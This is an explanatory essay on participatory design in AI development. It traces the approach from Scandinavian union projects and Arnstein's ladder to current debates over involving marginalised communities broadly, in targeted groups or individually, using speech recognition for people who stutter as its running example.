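# Participatory design with marginalised communities in AI development: when to involve many people, a few, or one

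## What is participatory design, and what does it mean to involve marginalised people in AI?

Participatory design means designing a technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Scandinavian trade unions and computer scientists developed its methods in the 1970s and 1980s. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence under the name "participatory AI". They often do so to involve marginalised communities, meaning groups pushed to the edge of economic, political or social life by the way institutions work.

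*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects. It included only those with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions about the problem, the data, the model, its deployment or its oversight. Trying out a nearly finished product on a few users does not usually count as participatory design, and the catalogue excluded user testing without such influence.

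Speech recognition illustrates the choices a team faces. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa have great difficulty with stuttered speech, according to the paper introducing *Boli* (2025), a dataset of recordings from people who stutter. *Cripping AI* (2026) describes systems that cut these speakers off or misunderstand them, and captioning software that removes stuttered speech by default. A company that wants to fix this could survey the public to learn how long a pause most people will tolerate before an assistant answers, but few respondents would stutter. It could work with a group of people who stutter, who know which errors cause them the most trouble. Or it could build a recogniser that adapts to one speaker.

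There are reasons to involve many people, a few, or one. The length of the pause affects everybody who uses the assistant, but interpreting a recording of stuttered speech takes experience most people lack. *Cripping AI* notes that stuttering also varies with the listener, the purpose and the setting. A system that suits the group on average may therefore suit a particular speaker badly.

### Unions in Scandinavia, peasants in Colombia

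In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided at its annual meeting to study new technology from the workers' side. The project that followed was the first major research project in Norway that a trade union ran without the employers (Nygaard and Terje Bergo, 1975, *The Trade Unions*). It produced textbooks, training courses and technology agreements, contracts between union and employer on how new machines come into the workplace. Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. According to *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994), all these projects started from the view that workers and employers have opposing interests and that researchers have a duty to support the weaker side.

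The unions also learned from these projects that bargaining over machines somebody else had designed was not enough. UTOPIA, which began in 1981, therefore set out to design an alternative computer system for laying out newspaper pages. Printers and programmers found formal system descriptions too abstract to discuss together, so they built mock-ups, with paper boxes for the mouse and the laser printer, and the printers used them to demonstrate how they worked.

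The printers' influence came from sources other than the famous mock-ups. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, lists unions with some 120,000 members in the graphic trades, a 1976 Swedish law on employees' right to take part in decisions, and public bodies that paid for most of the research. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, set out the reasoning behind this. Workers whom management appoints to a project group are likely to become "hostages" without real influence, so a union should join such a group only if it also runs a parallel group with its own expertise.

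Even with that backing, the results were modest. At *Aftonbladet*, the newspaper that piloted the system, management refused to reorganise work around it as the designers had planned, and the journalists' union opposed the experiment. Kraft and Bansler conclude that the approach had no major effect on daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces. Lundin is more positive, citing a 1990 observation that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than their British and American counterparts, though strong unions might explain that even if UTOPIA had no effect. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that the project served skilled printers at the expense of the women who worked as typists in the same trade.

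Participatory action research, a Latin American tradition, developed among people with much less bargaining power. In 1972 the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda founded a research group on the Caribbean coast to work with ANUC, a peasant association whose members were occupying large estates. According to Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda*, peasants had a say in what the group studied, and the researchers returned the results to them as workshops, radio programmes and illustrated histories that they could use in organising. Rappaport (2021), in *What was Research for the Peasants of Córdoba?*, went through Fals Borda's papers and found little evidence that the peasants did the research themselves. Peasants helped to select, tell and evaluate the stories for a series of historical comics, while the outsiders controlled how the material was gathered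 and distributed. The outsiders considered literacy essential and thought that farm work and activism left peasants little time for research. Government repression and quarrels on the left ended the collaboration within three years.

### Arnstein's ladder

Both traditions treat participation as a question of power. The best-known scale for grading that power is in Arnstein's (1969) *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, written in the United States after federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes had promised residents a say. Arnstein defined participation as a redistribution of power that brings in "the have-not citizens, presently excluded from the political and economic processes", and ranked what officials called participation on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens had.

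The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy. In manipulation, officials put residents on committees whose real purpose is to supply signatures and good publicity. In therapy, they set out to cure the participants. Arnstein describes a father whose baby died hours after a hospital doctor had sent them home. He complained to the local anti-poverty board, which invited him to child-care classes.

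Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein calls all three tokenism. Citizens may receive information, give their views and even sit on a board as advisers, but officials keep the right to decide.

On the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), citizens begin to gain control over decisions. Philadelphia's residents reached partnership when they won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month to run their organisation and hire staff, and the power to hold up any plan until the city had negotiated with them. New Haven's residents reached the next rung, delegated power. Their neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held eleven of the twenty-one board seats. No city in the programme reached full citizen control, because the elected council always kept the final say.

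About fifteen of the first seventy-five cities shared power with residents to a significant degree. In all but one of these, angry demands from residents had forced the city to negotiate. This fits the Scandinavian experience, where the union's power came from outside the design process.

### Four modes of participation in AI

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) compares nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to voting theory, and groups participants' degrees of power into four modes: consult, include, collaborate and own.

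Consulting people means asking for their preferences. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models' answers, as a participatory project. But the raters have no vote on what developers do with the ratings.

Including people means letting them deliberate on options that somebody else has drawn up. In a citizens' jury, for example, a small group of members of the public hears evidence on a question, such as whether a hospital should use AI to sort patients, and weighs the choices. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) list such juries in *Power to the People?* among the tools that people worried about the risks of machine learning have turned to.

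In collaboration, participants help create the options. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) worked with people who stutter on the rules for labelling stuttered speech. Speech recognisers learn from these labels. Speech-language pathologists using a common clinical instrument mark exactly where each stutter begins and ends. Tang and colleagues wanted people who stutter to shape the interpretation from the start, and they caution developers against the common practice of trimming breaths and pauses from training audio.

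Ownership means that participants both run the process and decide its outcome. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, enough to build speech recognition and other tools. They then kept the recordings from outside companies and wrote rules requiring any technology made from the data to primarily benefit Māori people. Birhane and colleagues describe both this case and Masakhane, an online community in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised their own research on machine translation for African languages and voted on the meeting agendas.

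Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should aim for ownership, whereas Arnstein considers consultation on its own a sham. One of Arnstein's own cases suggests that her view is too harsh. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation can therefore change a decision, but it does not guarantee a change, since the Denver planners were free to ignore what they heard.

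### Why, what, who and how

The mode alone says little about a project, so Delgado and colleagues add four questions that anyone can put to it.

One motive for participation is instrumental, since a speech recogniser built with people who stutter may work better. The other is normative, based on the view that people should have a say in what affects them even if the product is no better. A developer may also want legitimacy or profit, which can conflict with both motives.

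If participants can only rank options, whoever wrote the list has already made the larger decision. Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of them answered without knowing their other options, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, people surveyed about how long an assistant should pause have no chance to say that a phone line should not depend on voice recognition at all.

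Participatory projects differ in whom they involve. Designers in the Scandinavian tradition seek out the people a decision will affect, often marginalised people in particular. Organisers of deliberative forums draw a random sample of people so that the range of views resembles the population's. Often, project leaders just invite the people they can easily reach.

Participation can take different forms. A poll records people's existing opinions, while deliberation lets them change their minds as they hear evidence and argument. In a design workshop, the designers have to learn as well. How long people are involved also matters. Delgado and colleagues mention a social robot project whose designers interviewed participants, brainstormed ideas with them, and then took the final designs back to the community to check.

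### Where people can enter an AI project

Which decisions participants can influence depends heavily on when they are involved. Mushkani and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into five phases, from framing the problem to maintaining the system, and want affected communities to share in decisions, and even have a veto, throughout. They developed the scheme in workshops with twenty researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, so it largely reflects a professional view of what communities need. Six stages are more convenient here because each opens a different decision.

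| Stage | What people can help decide | In a speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build | What the problem is, and whether AI belongs in the answer | Whether a phone line should rely on voice recognition |
| Data | Whose data to use, how to label it, who controls it | Whether a repeated sound counts as an error |
| Model | What to optimise, and which mistakes are worst | Whether cutting in is worse than answering slowly |
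| Interface | What users see and can change | Whether captions keep or drop repetitions |
| Testing | Whose experience sets the standard | Whose speech goes into the test |
| Oversight | Who can complain, demand changes or stop the system | Who must act when an update makes recognition worse |

In Mushkani's catalogue, people most often take part in formulating the problem, in evaluation and in governance, and less often in developing or training the model. The catalogue includes only projects with documented influence, so it makes participation look more influential than it typically is. The projects in the 80 research papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed mostly limited participation to the interface.

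Foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, make it even harder for communities to participate at the model stage. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars, which no community process can afford. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) therefore expect participation to have the most effect on the systems that developers build on top of these models, where local knowledge can shape the training data and the rules of interaction. They also ask who should govern the foundation models themselves, but leave the question open.

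Involving people at many stages of a project does not prove that they influenced it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) examines a project that used AI to help citizens reimagine urban spaces. Citizens took part in framing the problem, creating data and evaluating results, but the project's public documents gave no way to trace a particular comment to a particular change in the model.

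### Marginalised people and minorities

Whether a group is marginalised depends on how institutions treat it, not on its size. Marginalised groups are often minorities, but not always. British administrators in colonial Africa ruled whole populations through local chiefs and, as Birhane and colleagues recount, claimed legitimacy from this appearance of participation. The people they ruled were a majority but had hardly any power. Conversely, a company's directors are a small minority but are not marginalised.

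The distinction matters in practice because a better-balanced sample doesn't by itself give people the means to challenge a decision. Arnstein describes a planning meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, in a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. The city proposed four playgrounds for the white part and two for the black part. Black representatives objected, an official answered with a long technical explanation about land costs, and the citizens endorsed the plan. Black residents were represented at the meeting and had spotted the unfairness, but they lacked the independent expertise to challenge the official.

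A group's position can also vary from one system to another. Someone who stutters may hold a senior job and still be shut out when their bank replaces its staff with a voice menu. Within marginalised communities, some people have more influence than others. The residents who sat on American planning bodies came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so the unemployed, the young and the poorest went largely unheard, much like the typists in the UTOPIA project.

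### Many people, a group, or one person

Broad participation seeks input from a whole population or from a sample meant to represent it. Targeted participation seeks input from the groups that a system is most likely to harm or help. In individual involvement, one person shapes a system for their own use. A project can combine these approaches, for instance by polling the public on how long a voice assistant should wait for a speaker to finish and letting people who stutter set the rules for labelling data.

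Involving one person often leads to a tailored design, a system that designers make or adapt for one person or one community. People sometimes call this a "one-off", which can be confused with a one-off consultation, a single survey or session with no further contact. The length of a consultation doesn't determine whom the system is for. A company can survey thousands of people once and ship the same product to everyone, while tailoring a system may require developers to get to know its users over a long period. The Florence project, which built computer systems for nurses between 1984 and 1987, found that an application had to fit the particular ward to be useful, and that nurses and designers first had to learn about each other's work. A speech recogniser for one person who stutters would probably also take time to develop, since a single recording session in a quiet room would not capture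 how that person speaks to a stranger on the phone.

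## Why involve marginalised people in designing AI?

Two of the four main arguments for involving marginalised people are instrumental: these people know about faults that designers miss, and working with them makes better products. The other two are normative: people have a right to shape the systems that govern their lives, and excluding them treats them as inferiors. The four arguments rest on different premises and can lead a team to involve different people.

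### People who bear a system's failures know about them

If every engineer building a voice assistant speaks fluently, they are all likely to assume that a silence means the speaker has finished. They could test the assistant on one another for months without noticing the mistake, while someone who stutters might notice it within a minute.

More careful testing by the same people would not help, because they would still miss the values they all share. Harding (1993) makes this point about science in general in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, arguing that repeating an experiment with different researchers tends to reveal only the values on which they differ. She proposes starting research from the lives of marginalised people, which raises questions that nobody in the dominant group has had reason to ask.

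Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, divide standpoint theory into two theses: social position shapes and limits what people know, and a marginalised position can bring some advantage in knowledge. Marx and his followers claimed that workers are better placed than owners to understand exploitation, and feminist scholars later adapted the claim. Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith: women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better women do the caring, the less those men notice that it is work.

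*Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) describes how people who work inside a group without belonging to it can see it especially well. In 1940 almost 60 per cent of employed African-American women were domestic workers. Those in white households could see that their employers owed their position largely to racism rather than talent, yet they never belonged to these families. The sociologist Judith Rollins took such a job for six months as research. Once, when her employers held a conversation in front of her as if she were not there, she took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they showed no sign of noticing.

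Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a post by philosophers, gives three reasons, none requiring special insight, why marginalised people have an advantage in understanding a problem they face: more experience of it, more incentive to understand it, and contact with other people who face it. Somebody who stutters has probably met more speech recognition errors than the engineers, has more reason to work out what triggers them, and may know others who have found ways round them.

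Intersectionality, a concept from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, makes it harder to decide whose experience counts. Race, class, gender and other systems of power combine, so nobody can understand their effects by looking at each separately. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026), a study of Dutch healthcare, gives the example of a Black queer patient, whose position differs from that of Black patients or queer patients in general.

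Testing for errors by sex and skin colour separately can hide a high error rate among dark-skinned women. Suppose a face recogniser fails for 30 per cent of dark-skinned women and 2 per cent of everyone else, and the test set has equal numbers of dark-skinned women, dark-skinned men, light-skinned women and light-skinned men. The team would find a 16 per cent error rate for women and the same rate for dark-skinned people, but neither breakdown would show the 30 per cent rate for dark-skinned women. Lin's *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice* cites research from 2018 in which facial analysis software largely misclassified women of colour.

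### What the knowledge argument does not show

Belonging to a marginalised group does not automatically make someone an expert on it. Harding writes that marginalised lives supply the problems and research agendas, "not the solutions". A person who stutters can tell a team that a voice assistant keeps interrupting them, but the team may need an engineer to find out whether the cause is the pause setting or the training data. Many standpoint theorists add that people have to achieve a standpoint by comparing experiences and working out what causes them.

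Members of a group also disagree. Collins expects Black women to share some perceptions but express them differently depending on class, region, age and sexuality. Harding goes further and writes that there is no typical woman's life, and that women's lives are in some respects opposed to each other.

An AI system can harm people without their being able to tell. Lin mentions an algorithm, widely used in US hospitals, that systematically gave fewer medical resources to Black patients. A patient who missed out on extra care could hardly have known how the algorithm treated thousands of others, so finding this kind of fault takes data on many patients. Replying to a reader, the philosophers at Cardiff University accept that one group's evidence may not be enough when the wrong is that one group is treated worse than another.

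The most serious gap in the knowledge argument is that people can supply knowledge without having any power. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a proletarian, though both started their thinking from such lives. A developer could likewise learn about marginalised people's lives by reading complaints or hiring an ethnographer. Both are useful, but a complaint form mostly collects answers to questions its author thought of, and Harding wants research to start from marginalised lives as the people living them understand them. The knowledge argument is therefore a good reason to talk repeatedly with people who experience the failures, but not enough reason to give them a vote.

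### Who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but thinks people often apply them badly. Táíwò, a Black philosophy professor, describes a phone call in which Helen, a freelance journalist, offered to give him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". The story was about a poor community, and Táíwò had not grown up in one like it either. His parents had entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into advanced classes and then university. If he had grown up in the community Helen had in mind, the call would probably never have happened.

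Elite capture happens when a group's best-off members control its agenda and resources. The people worst affected by an injustice are disproportionately likely to be in prison, underemployed or without internet access, so they rarely take part in decisions. This could easily happen in AI too. A company that recruits a disability panel by email and meets it during working hours will probably hear from people with flexible jobs and good internet connections. If the company then does whatever the panel recommends, it may neglect poorer disabled people while believing that it has consulted them.

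Táíwò's objection depends on the knowledge argument rather than refuting it, since the absence of the worst-off would matter less if they knew nothing that the panel didn't. The objection does mean that a company can't infer that it knows what a group knows just because some of the group's members took part.

Pearlman and Williams nonetheless defend deference in *Why You Ought to Defer*. They imagine a non-binary customer who tells a restaurant owner that marking the all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien is harmful. They think the owner should believe the customer unless there are stronger reasons not to, and should probably take the sign down even if still unconvinced. They reply to Táíwò that people should listen to a well-off Black colleague about racism in powerful institutions, but should not treat that colleague as representative and should seek out others too. If equally trustworthy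 members of a group disagree, the listener should suspend judgement and investigate. This is sound advice for an individual, but a developer with a release date may have to choose a setting before the disagreement is resolved.

Tilton and Toole think listeners should give marginalised people's testimony special weight and find out the reasons behind it, instead of aiming for deference. An owner who removes the sign without understanding the objection is unlikely to recognise the next mistake, and can only send anyone who asks why back to the customer. Understanding the reasons also suits design work better than deference does, because a team makes hundreds of small decisions that no participant will ever see. Pearlman and Williams reply that marginalised people may have neither the time nor the wish to explain themselves. That is a good reason not to demand explanations from a customer, but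 a weaker objection when a company pays willing participants to give them.

A team can also recruit people for their specific experience. The philosophers at Cardiff treat group membership as a stand-in for the experience that matters. If one member of a racial minority has suffered discrimination and another has escaped it, someone studying discrimination should ask the first. By the same reasoning, a bank should look for customers its phone line has cut off, not simply people who stutter. This helps the bank choose among the people it can find, but doesn't help it reach the rest.

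Táíwò's own answer is to build new institutions, and he gives the example of Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. The state's environmental department, which had fifty scientists, insisted that the water was safe and later produced a report that kept lead within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents worked with outside scientists, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the report was false. They were the first to know that something was wrong, but they needed laboratories to prove that it was lead. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was African-American, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them.

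### Better products

A company that cares about none of this may still want a product that works. Involving marginalised people can help if their knowledge reaches the people who make design decisions and those decisions then improve the product. According to Birhane and colleagues, large American corporations adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they wanted better office technology at lower cost. Consumers got some improvements, but the process did not necessarily benefit participants and was very unlikely to empower them.

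Developers can test this argument more easily than the others. It promises four different benefits, and each calls for its own measure.

| Claimed benefit | A possible test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare error rates on stuttered speech for versions built with and without participants | An average over all users can hide the difference |
| Fit | See whether people can finish the tasks that matter to them | Whoever picks the tasks decides what counts as success |
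| Trust | Ask users how far they rely on the system, and why | Trust can rise when the system is no better |
| Uptake | Count who starts using the system and who stays | People may have no alternative |

Accuracy is the simplest to measure, but average accuracy is a poor guide when the group is small. Suppose one user in a hundred stutters and a new speech recogniser cuts these users' error rate from 40 to 10 per cent. The overall error rate falls by only 0.3 percentage points. A company that looks only at the average has little reason to pay for that improvement.

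The argument therefore needs another premise to favour marginalised people in particular. In *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, Meg Young (2025) argues that input from the people most at risk leads to specific changes that protect everyone else too. The essay gives no measurements, and the claim is more plausible for some changes than for others. For example, a longer pause helps anyone who hesitates mid-sentence, but better labels for repeated sounds mainly help people who stutter.

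Involving people to build trust raises a different difficulty, because participation can improve their opinion of a result without improving the result. Lee and colleagues (2019) studied groups who used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Explaining the rules did not make the algorithm seem fairer to them. When the groups could discuss and change the division, they rated it significantly fairer, although 80 per cent of them changed nothing.

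Even where participation works, the product argument gives no reason to prefer it if a cheaper method, such as a larger dataset or a single expert consultant, would produce the same recogniser. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) make this criticism of every argument that rests on outcomes alone in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*.

### Justice and self-determination

Disability activists used the slogan "nothing about us without us" to demand a share in decisions, not just better products. The argument behind the slogan is that people are entitled to help determine the conditions of their own lives, so those who build or buy a system that sets these conditions must share control over it with the people affected.

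The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the word "domination" for institutional conditions that prevent people from determining their own actions or the circumstances in which they act. Wielinga and Buijsman apply the idea to software that public authorities use to look for benefit fraud. They cite research on Dutch municipalities, where civil servants often introduce such systems without a policy decision by elected politicians. Benefit claimants then have to live with the results of a system they had no part, even indirectly, in choosing.

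In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock argues that designers should begin with the people whom existing systems marginalise most, because their experience exposes the structural conditions that a design has to address. Lin's account of structural injustice, which builds on Young's, helps explain why good intentions are not enough. Engineers use the best data they can get, hospitals adopt the software, and doctors follow its suggestions. None of them intends harm, but together they can burden one group and benefit another when neither deserves it.

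On this view, a more accurate system may leave the injustice in place. A bank whose voice menu understood stuttered speech perfectly could still dismiss its phone staff without asking the customers who depend on them. Participants therefore need a say in whether to build the system at all. *AI From the Margins* lists the right to reject AI as one of its preconditions for participation.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that democratic control is the wrong remedy for injustices such as discriminatory hiring software, because it may not remove them. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process that effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help. That seems reasonable, but they offer no evidence for it.

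Self-determination is harder to apply to shared systems. The Māori speakers who recorded their language could set the rules for the recordings because the language and the recordings were theirs. But a bank's phone line serves all its customers. Those who stutter may want to reach a person at once, while those with poor eyesight may prefer a voice menu to an app, and neither group can determine the bank's service alone. Self-determination here can only mean a share of the control, and the slogan includes no rule for dividing it.

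### Equal standing

If a welfare agency built a fraud detector that never made a mistake, but did so without speaking to a single claimant, nobody would lose money or face a false accusation. Wielinga and Buijsman would still say that the agency had wronged the claimants, because it exercised power over them without treating them as equals. They call this a relational argument because they judge a procedure by the relations it creates between people as well as by its results. They consider domination, but also whether people in power show that they take others seriously.

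Part of the argument for involving marginalised people comes from work on courts. A judge who listens to people and speaks to them respectfully shows that they matter, which supports their self-respect, while an indifferent judge undermines it. Two requirements are drawn from this work: "voice", an opportunity to be heard, and "benevolence", meaning that decision-makers are willing to consider people's needs and make that willingness clear. A developer who collects comments and never responds meets neither requirement properly.

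Psychological research dating back to the 1970s has found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the process was fair, even if the decision goes against them. Wielinga and Buijsman interpret Lee and colleagues' experiment in the same way, arguing that people valued being able to discuss the algorithm's division even though most groups left it unchanged. They acknowledge that participants may instead have tried the alternatives and learned that the algorithm's division was already the best available.

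These studies measure whether people feel fairly treated, and a company could produce that feeling with a friendly hearing that it intends to ignore. Arnstein described officials doing much the same. The argument therefore depends mainly on its moral premise that people with power over others must treat them as equals. The studies show that many people care about this, but they do not prove the premise.

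Others reject the premise. The philosopher Sune Holm argues that an algorithm that helps doctors decide on referrals need only be accurate and fair to be legitimate. Holm's view is appealing in medicine, where many patients would rather be referred correctly than be heard. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge trade-offs and say that a just procedure can sometimes outweigh the best outcome, but they do not say when. I find no reason in their account to think that a small loss of respect should outweigh a missed cancer.

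Himmelreich adds that citizens of a democracy already have a say through elections. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for example, doesn't settle whether companies may replace their translators with AI. Voting also gives a minority little protection if the legislature ignores its interests.

### Which arguments call for whom

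If a developer already knew every fault in a system and how to fix it, the knowledge and product arguments would give no reason to involve anyone, but the arguments from self-determination and equal standing would be just as strong. This difference affects whom a team should approach and when it can stop involving people.

If marginalised people are involved for their knowledge of how AI fails, a team should specifically recruit people who have experienced its failures, in enough different circumstances to catch failures that affect only some of them. It can stop recruiting when further participants report nothing new. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find these people, since a group making up one per cent of the population would have about ten members in a sample of a thousand. Meg Young warns that randomly selected forums may also dilute the concerns of the most affected people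 with the opinions of others who have much less at stake.

If the aim is a better product, whom to involve depends on what the developer wants to improve. A developer should ask a broad sample of users if it wants to raise average satisfaction, but work with people who stutter if it wants to reduce errors for them. Either approach can leave out people who never use the system but are affected by its decisions, such as claimants whom a fraud detector flags.

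Self-determination favours targeted participation when the data or the tool belongs to one community, because outsiders then have little claim to a vote. When many groups share a system, they all have a claim, so self-determination favours broad participation. Equal standing also favours broad participation, because everyone under a system's power has the same claim to be heard. This is close to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

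Wielinga and Buijsman nevertheless want oppressed groups to be explicitly represented within a broad process. Following Iris Marion Young, they argue that a dominant group's outlook is easily mistaken for a neutral one, so an open invitation and a majority vote can leave other people unheard. But representation does not settle what to do when interests conflict. For example, most customers may want the voice assistant to answer quickly, while those who stutter need it to wait. Even if both groups understand the system well, a developer who has heard from both still has to decide how much each group's interests should count.

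## What are the arguments against broad participation?

Few people argue loudly against giving the public a say in AI. More often, according to Tech Policy Press' *The participatory turn*, those in charge dismiss participation as too slow, too complex or too costly. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes an explicit philosophical case against the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment.

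Himmelreich thinks that the case for broad participation is weak, and that such participation duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it causes injustice, creates its own moral problems, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For a welfare agency that wants a fraud detector, this would probably mean making the agency more accountable to the public rather than inviting every claimant to help design the software.

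### When does power need democratic approval?

Participation is expensive and slow, and it may lead to worse decisions. Himmelreich therefore wants to know why a system would need it to be legitimate, meaning that the people who run the system have a right to the power it gives them. Three conditions could supply a reason:

- **Coercion.** An institution forces people to do things, as a state does when it collects taxes.
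- **Pervasive impact.** It shapes people's lives so thoroughly that they can hardly live outside its influence.
- **Shared cooperative systems.** It involves people in a common scheme, such as an economy, whose benefits and burdens they have to divide.

As Wielinga and Buijsman read the test, any one of these is enough to create a need for democratic legitimacy.

Himmelreich argues that AI as such meets none of the conditions that would require it to have democratic legitimacy. When a court starts using software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, the software adds no new coercion, because the court could already send people to prison. The software's impact comes from the court's powers and the society around the court. It also doesn't draw anyone into a cooperative scheme, since the defendants already belonged to the same society. The court still needs democratic legitimacy, but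 on this view the software does not need its own.

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) accept that participation takes a lot of resources but dispute what Himmelreich says about coercion and impact. They do not take up the point about cooperative systems. They concede that a single application may create no new coercion. But hospitals, banks and courts now all rely on AI, so people in modern societies cannot opt out of it, which they call coercion in a broader sense.

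Being unable to opt out of a technology is a weak reason to involve everyone in designing it. Nobody can really opt out of electricity, for example, which is a good reason to regulate power companies but hardly a reason for every household to help design a substation. And someone who can't avoid AI altogether may still find it easy to avoid a particular system, such as a voice assistant.

Their reply on impact is stronger. Developers build values into a system when they decide, for instance, what counts as a fair prediction, and that decision affects some groups more than others. Suppose the court could choose between two versions of its software. One wrongly flags black and white defendants equally often, while the other is slightly more accurate overall but wrongly flags more black defendants. The court has the same powers either way, but different people go to prison, so part of the impact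 must come from the software's design.

Wielinga and Buijsman apply the conditions to particular systems. Social media networks and search engines could not exist without their algorithms, so no one can attribute the algorithms' influence to an older institution. Governments also use algorithms to check benefit claims or, in Austria, to profile job-seekers, and these systems are coercive as well as influential. Himmelreich could reply that the agencies were coercive before they used software and that the remedy is to make them more accountable. That reply is reasonable for a welfare agency but doesn't work for a search engine.

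The test therefore gives different results for different systems. A compulsory fraud detector and a dominant search engine both seem to need some democratic control, though the test doesn't settle what form it should take. A voice assistant that has several competitors and that people can switch off probably doesn't need it. The public has no obvious right to vote on the length of the pause, but the assistant's makers may still have good reasons to involve people who stutter, because they can learn from them.

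### Are elections and regulators enough?

Himmelreich considers new participatory bodies redundant because democracies already have legislatures, regulators and courts. Laws do leave many choices open, but this objection doesn't establish which institutions should make which choices.

Supporters of participation accept part of this argument. Birhane and colleagues write that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to settling some values and norms, and that exercises run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. People in a democracy have rights and can hold decision-makers to account, but a company decides what role its panel members have. A panel recruited by a face recognition company, for example, should not decide whether the police may use its software. But people who stutter can advise a company on how to label recordings without duplicating the work of a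 parliament.

Elected governments can also leave people out. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a system ordered by an elected government would not dominate citizens, who had at least an indirect part in the decision. But they think it could still oppress groups whose views nobody heard or properly considered before the government introduced it. A majority could legitimately vote for a policing tool that reinforces a stereotype about a minority.

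*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* supports making AI democratically legitimate but warns that wide participation could be too costly and cumbersome and would burden citizens heavily. It therefore proposes indirect democratic oversight. It also suggests that people could contest an AI system's decisions more directly and efficiently than those of a government department or a company.

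A right to contest decisions would take much less effort than participation in design, because only people with a complaint would need to do anything. But the harm has usually happened by the time somebody complains, and people cannot contest a fault they don't know about, as with the hospital algorithm that gave fewer resources to Black patients.

### The cost and who can afford it

If a voice assistant had 100 million users and each spent one hour considering a single design decision, the total would be about 50,000 years of full-time work. Nobody proposes consulting every user this way, and most organisers of public input would settle for a sample or an open invitation. Himmelreich's worry about who has the resources to take part applies to those methods too.

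Himmelreich writes that the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital", or the freedom to organise. This resembles Táíwò's worry about elite capture. An open invitation also lets a company say that everyone had the chance to speak, which makes the outcome harder to criticise than if its own staff had decided.

Maas and Moreno Inglés think broad participation is worth the burden if participants gain real power over decisions. They also reduce that burden by involving representative groups instead of everybody. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants, which would reward their work and help poorer people take part. They acknowledge that this has limits, because many people who claim unemployment benefits are unable to work and may also be unable to sit on a committee, so somebody else will have to find out what they need and represent their interests.

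Language is another barrier that money doesn't remove. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes work by Sharoff, who argues that deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary, style and forms of argument. Others may struggle to express their experiences in terms accepted in public debate. Sharoff explores whether AI could help by simplifying institutional language and turning everyday experiences into clear arguments, but warns that it may add bias or false information.

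*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI systems should make mass deliberation easier, but finds only that parts of the process can work in carefully designed settings. People with unusual experiences face a particular risk, because a language model that makes their accounts sound more like normal arguments may remove the odd details that made the accounts informative, much as captioning software removes the repetitions from stuttered speech.

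### Can the public make bad decisions?

Himmelreich also calls the demand for democratization "morally myopic", arguing that it leads to popular oversights and creates moral problems. A participatory exercise about AI could distract people from something more important. If a bank asks its customers how a voice menu should sound, they will probably talk about the menu, although closing the local branch may harm them more. A regulator responsible for banking as a whole would have a reason to consider both.

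Majority rule is a more familiar danger. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley criticises what he calls "homogenizing democracy", the belief that most people secretly or openly share the right values, so democracy means discovering those values and pushing minorities to go along. An AI company could act on this belief by polling the public on religion or family life and training one assistant to give everyone the majority's answer.

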